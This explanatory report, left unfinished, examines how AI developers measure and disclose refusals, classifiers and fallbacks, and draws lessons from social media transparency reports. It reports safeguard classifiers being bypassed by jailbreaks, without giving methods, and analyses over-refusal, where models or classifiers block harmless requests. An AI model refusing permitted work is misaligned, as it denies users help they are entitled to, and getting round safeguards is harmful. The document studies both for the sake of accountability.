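# What AI Developers Should Publicly Disclose About Refusals and Behavior Overrides

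## How refusals and behavior overrides work, and who needs to know about them

The companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide which requests a model should decline, and they revise those decisions often, sometimes within weeks. Outsiders mostly see the results one conversation at a time. A user whose question about a virus gets no answer may not know whether the company forbids the topic, whether an automatic filter misfired, or whether the model would have answered the same question last month. Some kinds of published information could settle such questions for users and for the governments that oversee these companies, but a company can also publish many figures about refusals without helping anyone answer them.

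A refusal is a response in which an AI system, either the model itself or a filter around it, declines all or part of a request. A behavior override is a developer's deliberate change to what a model would otherwise do, made by retraining it, giving it instructions, filtering its traffic or sending requests to a different model. A single override may shape millions of conversations. Many overrides produce refusals, others remove them, and a few alter answers without any refusal. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with one safeguard that weakened certain answers in a way "not visible to the user" and affected, by Anthropic's estimate, about 0.03% of traffic.

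### What counts as a refusal

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines refusals as cases where a model declines or fails to fully carry out an instruction. It separates requests that a model cannot fulfil, for example because it lacks the necessary tool or the question has no answer, from requests that it should not fulfil. Only the "should not" cases reflect a company's rules about harm, so a count that combines both kinds is hard to interpret.

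Refusals also come in degrees. A strict refusal gives the user no substantive help. Partial compliance helps with some of the request but hedges, leaves things out or adds warnings. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. Because a model may announce a refusal and then help anyway, they had another model sort the 3,200 responses by what each one delivered. The models declined in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partly in 4%. A safety filter blocked the remaining 2%, which the researchers excluded from further analysis. About 39% of the declining responses still gave the user substantive help, such as safer information in place of what the user wanted.

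The refusal rate for this set of responses could therefore be roughly 47% (strict refusals only), 77%, 79% (adding the filter's blocks) or 83% (adding partial compliance). Any of these figures would be honest if its publisher stated the definition used. Researchers do not agree on a definition. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "partial refusal" for an answer that does what the user asked but includes a disclaimer, while Li and colleagues would count the same answer as full compliance.

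Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines a request that is harmless under the developer's own policy. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applies the term to any refusal of a benign task, such as translating or rephrasing a text, no matter how sensitive the text is.

### The layers of control

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update on the GPT-6 Astra model, describes trained refusals, automatic classifiers and after-the-fact detection of misuse as layers of one system. Anthropic layers its safeguards in much the same way. The layers differ in who can change them, how quickly, and how much of the change a user would notice.

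The first source of refusals is the trained model, which the developer has taught to decline certain requests. Only the developer can change this behavior through retraining in the models it hosts. Retraining usually takes weeks or longer, and the changes tend to be released with a new version. The effect can be large. On OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A user can see that the model has declined but learns little about who made that decision. Li and colleagues found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the developer's rules.

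A system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer or business gives a model before the user's first message, and it does not normally appear in the conversation. Whoever runs the service can rewrite it without retraining the model, so it is probably the fastest layer to change. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically updates the prompt for its own apps. It publishes one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions. The updates do not reach businesses that connect to Claude through the API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, so refusals in the app can change while refusals in those businesses' products stay the same.

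Safeguard classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model, that screen requests or outputs and block or reroute those they flag. The developer controls them and can retrain them faster than the main model. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding. Anthropic accepts some of these errors deliberately, setting its classifiers to trigger on a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

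What users see of a classifier depends on the product. Businesses on the API receive a response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, though the category can be blank. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) noted at the model's launch that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals arrive with the same marking, so a business that only counts markings counts both together. The cause may also be something the user didn't type. The classifiers on Anthropic's Opus 5 model also read files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

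When a request is flagged, the company can send it to a less capable model instead of blocking it, which is called a fallback. Anthropic chooses the default routes and can change them on its servers without customers doing anything. In its apps, fallback is on unless the user turns it off, and a notice and a label show which model replied. API customers have to set it up themselves. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar practice at OpenAI, whose coding tool Codex sends suspicious cybersecurity requests to the weaker GPT-5.2 and also shows a notice. However, The Decoder reported that in 2025 ChatGPT moved emotionally sensitive messages to a stricter model without notifying users.

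One flag can affect many answers. After a fallback, Anthropic's apps stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and the API can route later messages directly to that model for about an hour. A count of flags would not include those later answers.

The outermost layer of control is the account. OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to its strongest cybersecurity models when the customer's traffic crosses set thresholds, and the customer receives an error code, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. If the customer has given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access. Customers can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

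Account-level changes can be much less obvious than a ban. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and to apply tighter limits when it knows or predicts a user is under 18. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same model and get different answers, and neither can easily find out.

### What a company could disclose, and to whom

Companies could publish, among other things, how often their models refuse requests and when the rules or the model's behavior change. Reporting changes calls for dates more than totals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on tests, risks and safeguards that accompanied the model, has a dated change log, but its entries mostly cover test results and added products, with little on what the model declines to do.

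Developers can also remove refusal behavior by retraining a model. OpenAI and its outside testers use "helpful-only" versions of Astra to measure dangerous capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Some reduced-refusal versions go to chosen customers, including governments. A developer can make such a version without retraining by changing the filters around the model, which may be all Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced at launch that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. With either method, refusal figures for the public model do not apply to the reduced-refusal version.

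In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should start with the decisions their readers have to make, because different audiences need different information. (Both have professional ties to Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations for companies.) Much of their work concerns investors, but the same reasoning applies to disclosures about refusals.

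A notice at the time of a refusal or override helps users more than an annual total, because they have to decide whether to rephrase the question, take it elsewhere or accept the answer as the model's best effort. A business customer, such as a firm that makes hospital software, has to decide whether to build on a model at all, so it needs to know how often the model refuses ordinary medical questions. Researchers can use a dated record of overrides to choose what to test next. If a model's answers change between March and May, for example, the record can help them decide whether to look for a deliberate change or an accident.

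Regulators must decide which companies to investigate, so they need evidence that safeguards have weakened and a list of the model versions that lack them. Legislators must decide whether to require disclosure at all, and a rule would be of little use to them if the companies' numbers couldn't be compared.

### What an overall refusal rate contains

A single overall refusal rate might seem to serve all of these readers. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as the "reject rate", the number of rejected queries divided by the total number of queries, and cautions that it needs context and companion measures. The reason becomes clear once the rate is split into its parts:

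R = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here R is the overall refusal rate and p is the share of requests that the system should refuse. The catch rate, c, is the share of those requests that it does refuse. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses or reroutes. R equals the catch rate on a test with only harmful prompts (p = 1) and the false positive rate on a test with only harmless ones (p = 0). Live traffic contains both kinds of prompt, so its R combines the two rates.

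Two imaginary companies have users who send mostly harmless requests. For Company A, R is 0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.010, or about 1.47%. For Company B, it is 0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.014, or about 1.46%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests it should refuse (p) | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 95% | 60% |
| False positive rate (f) | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| **Overall refusal rate (R)** | **1.47%** | **1.46%** |
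| Harmful requests refused, per million requests | 4,750 | 600 |
| Harmful requests answered, per million requests | 250 | 400 |
| Harmless requests refused, per million requests | 9,950 | 13,986 |

Although the totals match, the companies' safeguards differ greatly. Company B answers more harmful requests than Company A, even though it receives only a fifth as many. About one in three of Company A's refusals is correct, compared with one in 24 of Company B's.

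This happens because harmful requests are rare in the example, so false positives make up most of R. If Company A's catch rate fell from 95% to 60%, its overall rate would fall only from 1.47% to about 1.3%, and a rise in false positives from 1.0% to just under 1.2% would offset even that drop. A reader also can't easily calculate the catch rate from R. Someone who knew Company A's R and p exactly, but overestimated f by a tenth of a percentage point, would calculate a catch rate of about 75% instead of the true 95%. Estimating p is also hard, because it requires finding the harmful requests that the safeguards missed.

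The same arithmetic applies to real announcements. In early August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. This drop could come from fewer false positives, a lower catch rate, or both. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm). That suggests fewer false positives, but readers would need the catch rate before and after the change to be sure.

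### Three tests for a published figure

The first test is whether a reader can draw a conclusion from the figure. Anthropic states that, as of September 2026, its false positive rates are lowest for biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. Those are the only categories in which it charges for refusals that come before any output. A biologist can conclude that harmless requests are less likely to be blocked in biology than in cybersecurity. But the ranking does not show whether the classifier blocks one harmless request in ten or one in a thousand.

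Figures should also be comparable across companies and over time. Whether they are depends largely on the denominator, the total against which a company measures them. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, while OpenAI expects its API cybersecurity checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic". A session may contain one request or a hundred, so readers can't convert a share of sessions into a share of traffic. Even one company's figures may not be comparable from year to year. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards generally can't be compared directly with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

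Finally, a company could use fallback to make its refusal rate look better without improving anything. When a fallback model answers a flagged request on Anthropic's API, the final response can be marked as an ordinary completion instead of a refusal. If a company counted only final refusals, rerouting requests it used to block would lower its published rate, even though the better model would still refuse the same requests.

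## What social media transparency reports revealed and what they left out

Social media companies have published transparency reports about their moderation since about 2010. The reports usually cover government demands, copyright claims and enforcement of the company's own rules. Some disclosed information the public had no other way to learn. Others gave large, precise figures from which readers could learn almost nothing about how much harmful material people saw or how many harmless posts the company had removed by mistake.

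### From voluntary counts to legal duties

Google's 2010 transparency report, an early model, listed more than 1,200 government requests from 36 jurisdictions to remove content or hand over information (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*). LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon published their own. The number of companies publishing reports rose from six in 2012 to more than 60 in 2015, with many joining after Edward Snowden disclosed surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013.

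These early reports mostly counted demands from outside the company. In 2015 the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report on how it enforced its own rules. In 2018 a group of civil society organizations and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles, which asked companies to publish how many posts they removed and how many accounts they suspended, to tell affected users why, and to let them appeal. Researchers later used a 2021 revision of the principles to grade the large platforms. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) summarizes their findings that Snapchat complied fully but many platforms fell short on how they handled users' reports of bad content.

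Because reporting was voluntary, companies could stop whenever they chose. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms then dropped steeply, and X (formerly Twitter) stopped updating its transparency center.

Governments had begun to require reports by then. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, took full effect in 2018. It required any social network that received more than 100 complaints a year about unlawful content to publish a report every six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Union followed in 2022 with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires periodic reports with totals and a separate record, called a statement of reasons, for each moderation decision. Platforms send these records to a public database that opened in September 2023. Platforms with at least 45 million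 monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties and must report twice a year.

### What the reports made visible

Transparency reports succeeded most clearly in disclosing government demands. Google's 2010 report listed 398 requests from Brazil to remove more than 19,000 items. Few Brazilians could have learned this on their own. The figure was also fairly easy to trust, because a company can count requests without judging whether the content was harmful.

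The first DSA reports exposed gaps in moderator staffing. X had over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Polish, Italian, Dutch and several other languages. Polish readers could use these figures to judge how well X was staffed to moderate posts in their language, without knowing anything about its algorithms.

Over two years, users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions and won reversals in 30% of them, according to European Commission figures that Agence Europe reported. The Commission also found that platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, not because someone had reported the content as illegal. The 99% figure is relevant to debates about government censorship, but it partly reflects how companies classify their decisions. LinkedIn and Pinterest, for example, classify content that breaks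 both the law and their own rules as a violation of their rules.

### How Facebook could report 97% while removing a few percent

For years Facebook published a "proactive detection rate" for hate speech. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Kantor, 2020), a post on the company's site, defines it as the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it. The rate rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% by late 2020, and in October 2021 Facebook put it at over 97%.

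That same autumn, the press obtained internal documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen, which contained much lower numbers. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts that generated just 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech. In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. These estimates appear in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

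The figures are compatible because the proactive rate is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, while the leaked estimates are shares of all the hate speech on the platform, including what Facebook missed. Suppose users post 100,000 hateful items and Facebook removes 4,000 of them, 3,880 that its software found first and 120 that users reported. The proactive rate is 97%, even though 96% of the hate speech stays up.

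The same example shows how the rate can rise while the service gets worse. If Facebook made complaining harder and so removed only 60 items after user reports, the result would be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed because software found them first | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| Removed after a user report | 120 | 60 |
| Never removed | 96,000 | 96,060 |
| **Proactive detection rate** | **97.0%** | **98.5%** |
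| **Share of hate speech removed** | **4.0%** | **3.9%** |

According to internal documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, around 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal concluded that these changes made Facebook's detection technology look more successful in the company's public statistics than it was.

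Facebook disputed the comparison. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the leaked figure covered only automatic removals, not posts that human reviewers took down or that Facebook showed to fewer people, the Daily Maverick reported. The objection is partly fair, because the leaked estimates probably understate how much Facebook did about hate speech. But the company declined to say what share of hate speech it demoted, so outsiders couldn't calculate a better number. One leaked document also used broader wording, estimating that "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate", according to CBS News' *Whistleblower*.

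The rate was easy to misread even if no one meant to mislead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that the company removes 94% of the hate speech it finds. His statement nearly reversed the published metric, which was the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before users reported it. Neither version measures how much hate speech Facebook never found.

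Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, conceded in a reply to the leaks that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and wrote that readers should look at prevalence instead (Rosen, 2021, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*). Meta, Facebook's parent company, still lists both measures in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

### How prevalence sampling works

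Prevalence is the estimated share of everything people see that breaks the rules, including what the company missed. Facebook first published it for hate speech in November 2020. The method works roughly like this:

1. The company defines the violation, in this case attacks on people based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability.
2. It draws a representative sample of content views from the period, regardless of whether anyone flagged the content. A post with a million views is therefore far more likely to enter the sample than a post with ten.
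3. Reviewers who cover different languages and regions label each sampled item as violating or not.
4. The company divides the number of violating views by the number of sampled views.

From July to September 2020, hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of content views, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Within about a year, that share had fallen to 0.05%.

Such a precise estimate takes a lot of labeling because violations are rare. If reviewers labeled 10,000 views and found ten violations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%. To get a 95% confidence interval as narrow as 0.10% to 0.11% from a simple random sample, a company would need to label around 1.6 million views. It could label fewer by sampling more heavily where it expects violations and correcting for that in the calculation. A prevalence figure without a margin of error is hard to use, particularly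 when the company claims a small improvement.

Removal counts are easier to produce than prevalence estimates but much harder to interpret. Facebook removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and 22.1 million in the third, according to Fortune (2020). The drop could mean that users posted less hate speech, that the software caught less of it, or that the company had changed a rule. Prevalence can at least distinguish between the first two explanations, because missed hate speech raises prevalence and lowers the removal count.

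Even a tiny percentage of Facebook's total views can be a large number. The Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, calculated that Facebook's figure could mean as many as 10 billion views of hate speech a week. The average also doesn't show who sees it. Two platforms can both report 0.05% when one has hate speech spread thinly across all users and the other has most of it aimed at a small minority. The company also writes the definition of hate speech and trains the people who apply it. Facebook promised an independent audit of its metrics by the accounting firm EY, which could check the procedure, but a reader might still object to the definition.

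Prevalence also doesn't measure wrongful removals. A platform that deleted every doubtful post would have very low prevalence but would wrong many users. Rosen himself wrote that a lower threshold for automatic removal would risk harming people who describe or condemn hate speech. A similar measure for AI refusals would reflect the harmful requests a safeguard misses but not its false positive rate.

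### Germany's fine for a count that left complaints out

Complaint totals depend on what a company decides to count as a complaint. Facebook gave German users two ways to complain about content, one of them a special channel for NetzDG, but its report for the first half of 2018 included only complaints from the special channel, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019).

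In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over the report (Drabiniok, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, 2019). It was the first fine against a social network since the full law took effect, and Facebook said it would appeal (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2019).

Facebook's total misled readers about how many complaints German users were making, even if every complaint in it was real. A reader with only the published report would have seen a low number and might have taken it for good news. The regulator could act because the law defined the duty and gave an agency power to enforce it.

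### What auditors found in the EU's database

The DSA's database should have prevented much of this, since it records each decision and anyone can download the data. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, then compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports.

The records left out a lot of detail. None of the eight platforms filled in the optional field for the language of the content, although most almost certainly know it. No record mentioned a financial penalty such as loss of advertising income, even on YouTube, which is known for policing what its creators can earn money from. About 83% of YouTube's records included a keyword for the violation, but that keyword was always "other".

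Some companies' database entries contradicted their own reports. TikTok's report put automatic removals at 45% of non-advertising content, while its database records put them at 95% for a partly overlapping period. Facebook and Instagram described fully automated removal in their reports but labeled none of their database records that way.

X's database entries were hard to believe. The company marked every decision as made without automation and on the day the content appeared. It classed 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, the category for content such as AI-generated images. But in its own report, X described automated enforcement and listed 2.05 million actions over 54 days, while the database contained only 466,400 records from X over 100 days.

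Not every error was the companies' fault. At first the database had no way to record action against an account rather than a single post, so several platforms chose "other" and typed in an explanation. Snapchat attributed hundreds of reports to "trusted flaggers", an official EU status that nobody held yet, apparently because it ran its own program with the same name. Still, researchers who looked at different samples had similar complaints. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and statistical study of 131 million records from a wider range of platforms, concluded that relying on companies' descriptions of their own decisions limited what the database could show. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, reviews earlier research that found platforms met the formal requirements but left out many informative optional details.

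### What standard templates changed in 2026

The EU responded by standardizing the reports. From July 2025 all companies had to use the same machine-readable template, categories and reporting periods, and the first reports in this format appeared in February 2026. The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that readers could now "easily compare" how many decisions platforms made about problems such as scams or cyber violence. The Commission also aligned the database's categories with the template so that outsiders could check the reports against the database.

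The common format made outside work easier. In *New: Cross-Platform EU DSA Transparency Dashboard for VLOPs*, Maynard combined data from 30 services into one public tool, which would have taken far more work when each company chose its own layout.

But the numbers often still did not match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the new reports with 630 million database records for the second half of 2025. The table gives the totals for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, which should have been about the same in both sources.

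| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
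| X | none | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report included more than 170 times as many actions as its records in the database. Snapchat's database records included about 1.76 million actions that followed users' notices of illegal content, but its report included only 2,961. The researchers can't tell which source is more accurate, or whether the differences came from errors, timing or different readings of the rules. Their comparison also assumes that matching fields describe roughly the same activity. All eight platforms had some kind of problem, and X went 52 days without submitting any records.

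Reported user numbers could also be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after the researchers added 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists to the population, the reported figure was 1.65 times the total. Dividing Dutch removals by that figure would make the removal rate per user look too low.

Companies also revise their reports. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original less than five weeks after publication. Snap kept the old version available, which is good practice because researchers who notice a changed figure can then check whether Snap corrected it or they copied it down wrong.

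### Why near-perfect accuracy can mean little

The templates also include measures of how well automated moderation performs. Facebook reported that 100% of all decisions were right (accuracy), 96% of flagged items broke the rules (precision), and the system caught 52% of rule-breaking items (recall, which for refusals is the catch rate).

A system's accuracy can round to 100% even if it misses almost half of what it is looking for. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. It would make roughly 500 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy would be 99.95%, compared with 99.9% for a system that never flagged anything.

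YouTube reported accuracy of about 99% but recall of only 0.15% for user content, and recall of 99.96% for advertisements. It seems more likely that the company calculated the two recall figures differently than that its systems miss nearly all rule-breaking user content. The EU also required performance figures for each of its 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

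The law is part of the problem. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that the DSA requires an indicator of accuracy but does not define accuracy. The DSA also does not require companies to state in advance what error rate they consider acceptable, so readers have no target to judge them against.

The three authors work at Meta, and their paper is purely theoretical, but it contains a useful way to check a company's claims from its appeals. When a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it admits that the removal was wrong by its own standard. The number of reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, however few people appeal. In symbols, a company has missed its target if

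(1 − ε) × R / D > b

where D is the number of removals, R is the number of those removals that the company later reversed, b is the error rate it had promised not to exceed, and ε is the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error (a goodwill gesture, say). In the paper's example, a platform makes a million removals, reverses 47,000 and has promised at most 3% errors. Reversals alone amount to 4.7%. The company could escape the conclusion only if more than 36% of its reversals were not real admissions.

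Reversals on appeal can expose a company's mistakes, but a low number doesn't show that it made few, because few people may have appealed. The 30% reversal rate in the EU doesn't give the error rate for all decisions either, because people are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong.

### Proposals to extend the reports to AI

Researchers suggested similar reports for AI companies while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the debate about AI harms lacked data. Nobody outside the companies knew how often people used chatbots to diagnose themselves, or how often they got around safety filters.

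They proposed that AI companies report on each category of harmful output. A company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, state how often it occurred, describe how it enforces its terms of service, and analyze how well safeguards such as filters work. The categories would cover deliberate misuse, bad advice that users rely on, and harmful output that nobody requested, such as sexualized images that an avatar app made from ordinary photos. Of these disclosures, the analysis of safeguards comes closest to a catch rate. They do not list wrongful refusals as a harm, so a company could follow the proposal in full without disclosing how many harmless questions its model declined.

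In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani and colleagues credit social media companies with gathering information in one place, organizing it under predictable headings and, at their best, explaining the context. But platform reports lacked contents chosen by someone other than the company, a standard form, and a clear method for every statistic, and they wanted AI reports to have all three. They built the reports from 100 indicators, and in the published version they found that 57 of these were not covered by any of six major government policies.

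The EU has since tried much of this with social media. An outside body chose what the reports must contain and imposed a common template, but YouTube's two recall figures still can't be sensibly compared. A template for AI developers would need to define terms such as "refusal" as well as name the columns. Trujillo and colleagues also recommend that software check each file against the template before publication. This would catch country codes in a language column, but not a badly measured recall figure.

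### How far the comparison with AI holds

Social media posts are often public, so outsiders can collect some and check a company's figures against them. Conversations with AI systems are mostly private. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this makes AI reporting more urgent, but it also makes the reports harder to verify. Researchers can send test prompts to a model, but they can't sample what other people asked it.

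An AI developer can sample its users' conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is affordable because a company needs only a small sample to estimate how often something happens, and AI can pick out the conversations that people should review. Rare harms may require a larger sample, however, and the AI may miss some harmful conversations. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations and reviewers find that a fifth of those are harmful, or 0.2% of the total. If one in 2,000 of the unflagged conversations is also harmful, the true figure is about 0.25%, and a company that reviewed only flagged conversations would miss a fifth of the harmful ones. The company therefore has to sample some unflagged conversations too, which means that people will read private and mostly innocent exchanges. Privacy rules and users' expectations may limit how much of this review it can do.

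Sampling could be even more useful for refusals than it was for hate speech. Platforms sample content that people saw, which excludes anything the company had already removed. An AI developer could sample both answered and refused requests and have reviewers decide which ones the model should have refused under the company's policy. This would show the difference between the two imaginary companies with nearly identical refusal rates. In a sample of 100,000 requests, the model should refuse only about 100, so Company B's catch rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Readers could still see that it was much lower than Company A's.

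Counting refusals the way platforms count takedowns would work less well. Reviewers would have only the request to judge because the refused answer never existed, whereas a post exists before it is taken down and its author can usually say what it contained. A user may also rephrase a question three times before getting help, which could count as three refusals or as one completed task.

The appeals check is also hard to apply to chatbots. Someone who loses an account may well appeal, but someone whose chatbot declines a question about medication will more likely reword it or try another chatbot. Without formal reversals, the developer has no list of admitted mistakes. It could create one by letting users contest refusals and having staff review a share of those cases. The number of mistakes found would again be a minimum, but it would be useful if the company had stated its target error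 rate beforehand.

A deeper difference is that Facebook's figures describe what users posted and how the company responded, while an AI developer's figures on harmful output describe its own product. A high number is therefore more embarrassing for the developer and possibly a greater legal risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The developer can also retrain a model to avoid a subject, which may change millions of later answers without removing any posts or necessarily triggering a filter. A database with one record per decision, like the EU's, could record only the retraining itself, with its date and a description of what the developer changed.

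Google's original 2010 format may be the easiest to adapt for AI. If a government asks a developer to make a model refuse a topic, or to stop refusing one, the developer can log and date the request. It can count such requests without classifying private conversations. But one request could affect every user in a country, so a report would also need to describe what each government asked for and what the company did.

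## What AI developers publish about refusals today

AI developers publish most of their refusal figures in system cards. These mostly give results on prompts that the company chose before release, unlike social media reports, which count what happened to real posts. Figures from live use are scarcer and tend to appear in announcements and help pages.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra two days apart, which makes the two convenient to compare. Anthropic published another card in November, with Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that card section by section. The card's sections on cybersecurity and harmful requests have the same section numbers as in the September card, and this stable layout makes it easier to follow Anthropic's models over time.

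### Anthropic's figures for harmful and harmless requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports two main rates for single questions. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the model's answer did not help with the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of sensitive but harmless prompts that the model declined. Both sets of prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them through the API without a system prompt and again on its app with a nearly final version of the app's system prompt.

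| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, API | Same, Claude app | Over-refusal, API | Same, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 fails on about 5.3% of harmful requests, up from about 3.1% for Fable 5. The app's system prompt cuts those failures to under 0.5%, but it also makes the model refuse about one harmless prompt in 300. A business that builds on the API doesn't get that system prompt automatically, so it can conclude from these figures that it needs its own safety instructions. Nobody outside Anthropic could have concluded this if the company had published only the app's figures.

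Some of the failures are milder than the word suggests. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to inject more safely. A different grader might have passed many of the answers marked as failures. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test conservatively, and that many of those answers actively discouraged drug use.

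Longer conversations produce much lower scores. For single questions about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.3% of the time on the API. When another Claude model played a user over many turns, using a persona and tactics written by Anthropic's policy staff, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of conversations on the API and 94% on the app. The earlier Mythos 5 scored 54% on the API. The 60% and 54% scores each have a margin of error of 14 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether the newer model is better. Anthropic also warns against comparing these scores across topics, because each topic has its own grading rubric.

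The 0% for over-refusal is the easiest number in the card to misread. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, including the classifiers that reroute requests about cybersecurity and biology. What a user meets is the combined false positive rate:

f = 1 − (1 − m) × (1 − k)

Here m is the share of harmless requests that the model itself refuses, and k is the share of the rest that a classifier stops. If m is 0% and k is 2%, one harmless request in 50 gets blocked or rerouted, but the card's figure is still 0%. The card acknowledges that the classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic tells people who use the model for routine cybersecurity work to expect "high fallback rates". The classifiers also affected outside tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports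 that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on about 8% of tasks in one firm's general test.

Anthropic refers readers to the Opus 5 card for most of the method. It describes the prompts by topic and language but doesn't publish them or say how many there are, so outsiders can't rerun the test. They also can't directly compare the numbers in old and new cards, since the company says its "routine evaluation updates" change the results for earlier models.

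### What OpenAI measures instead of refusals

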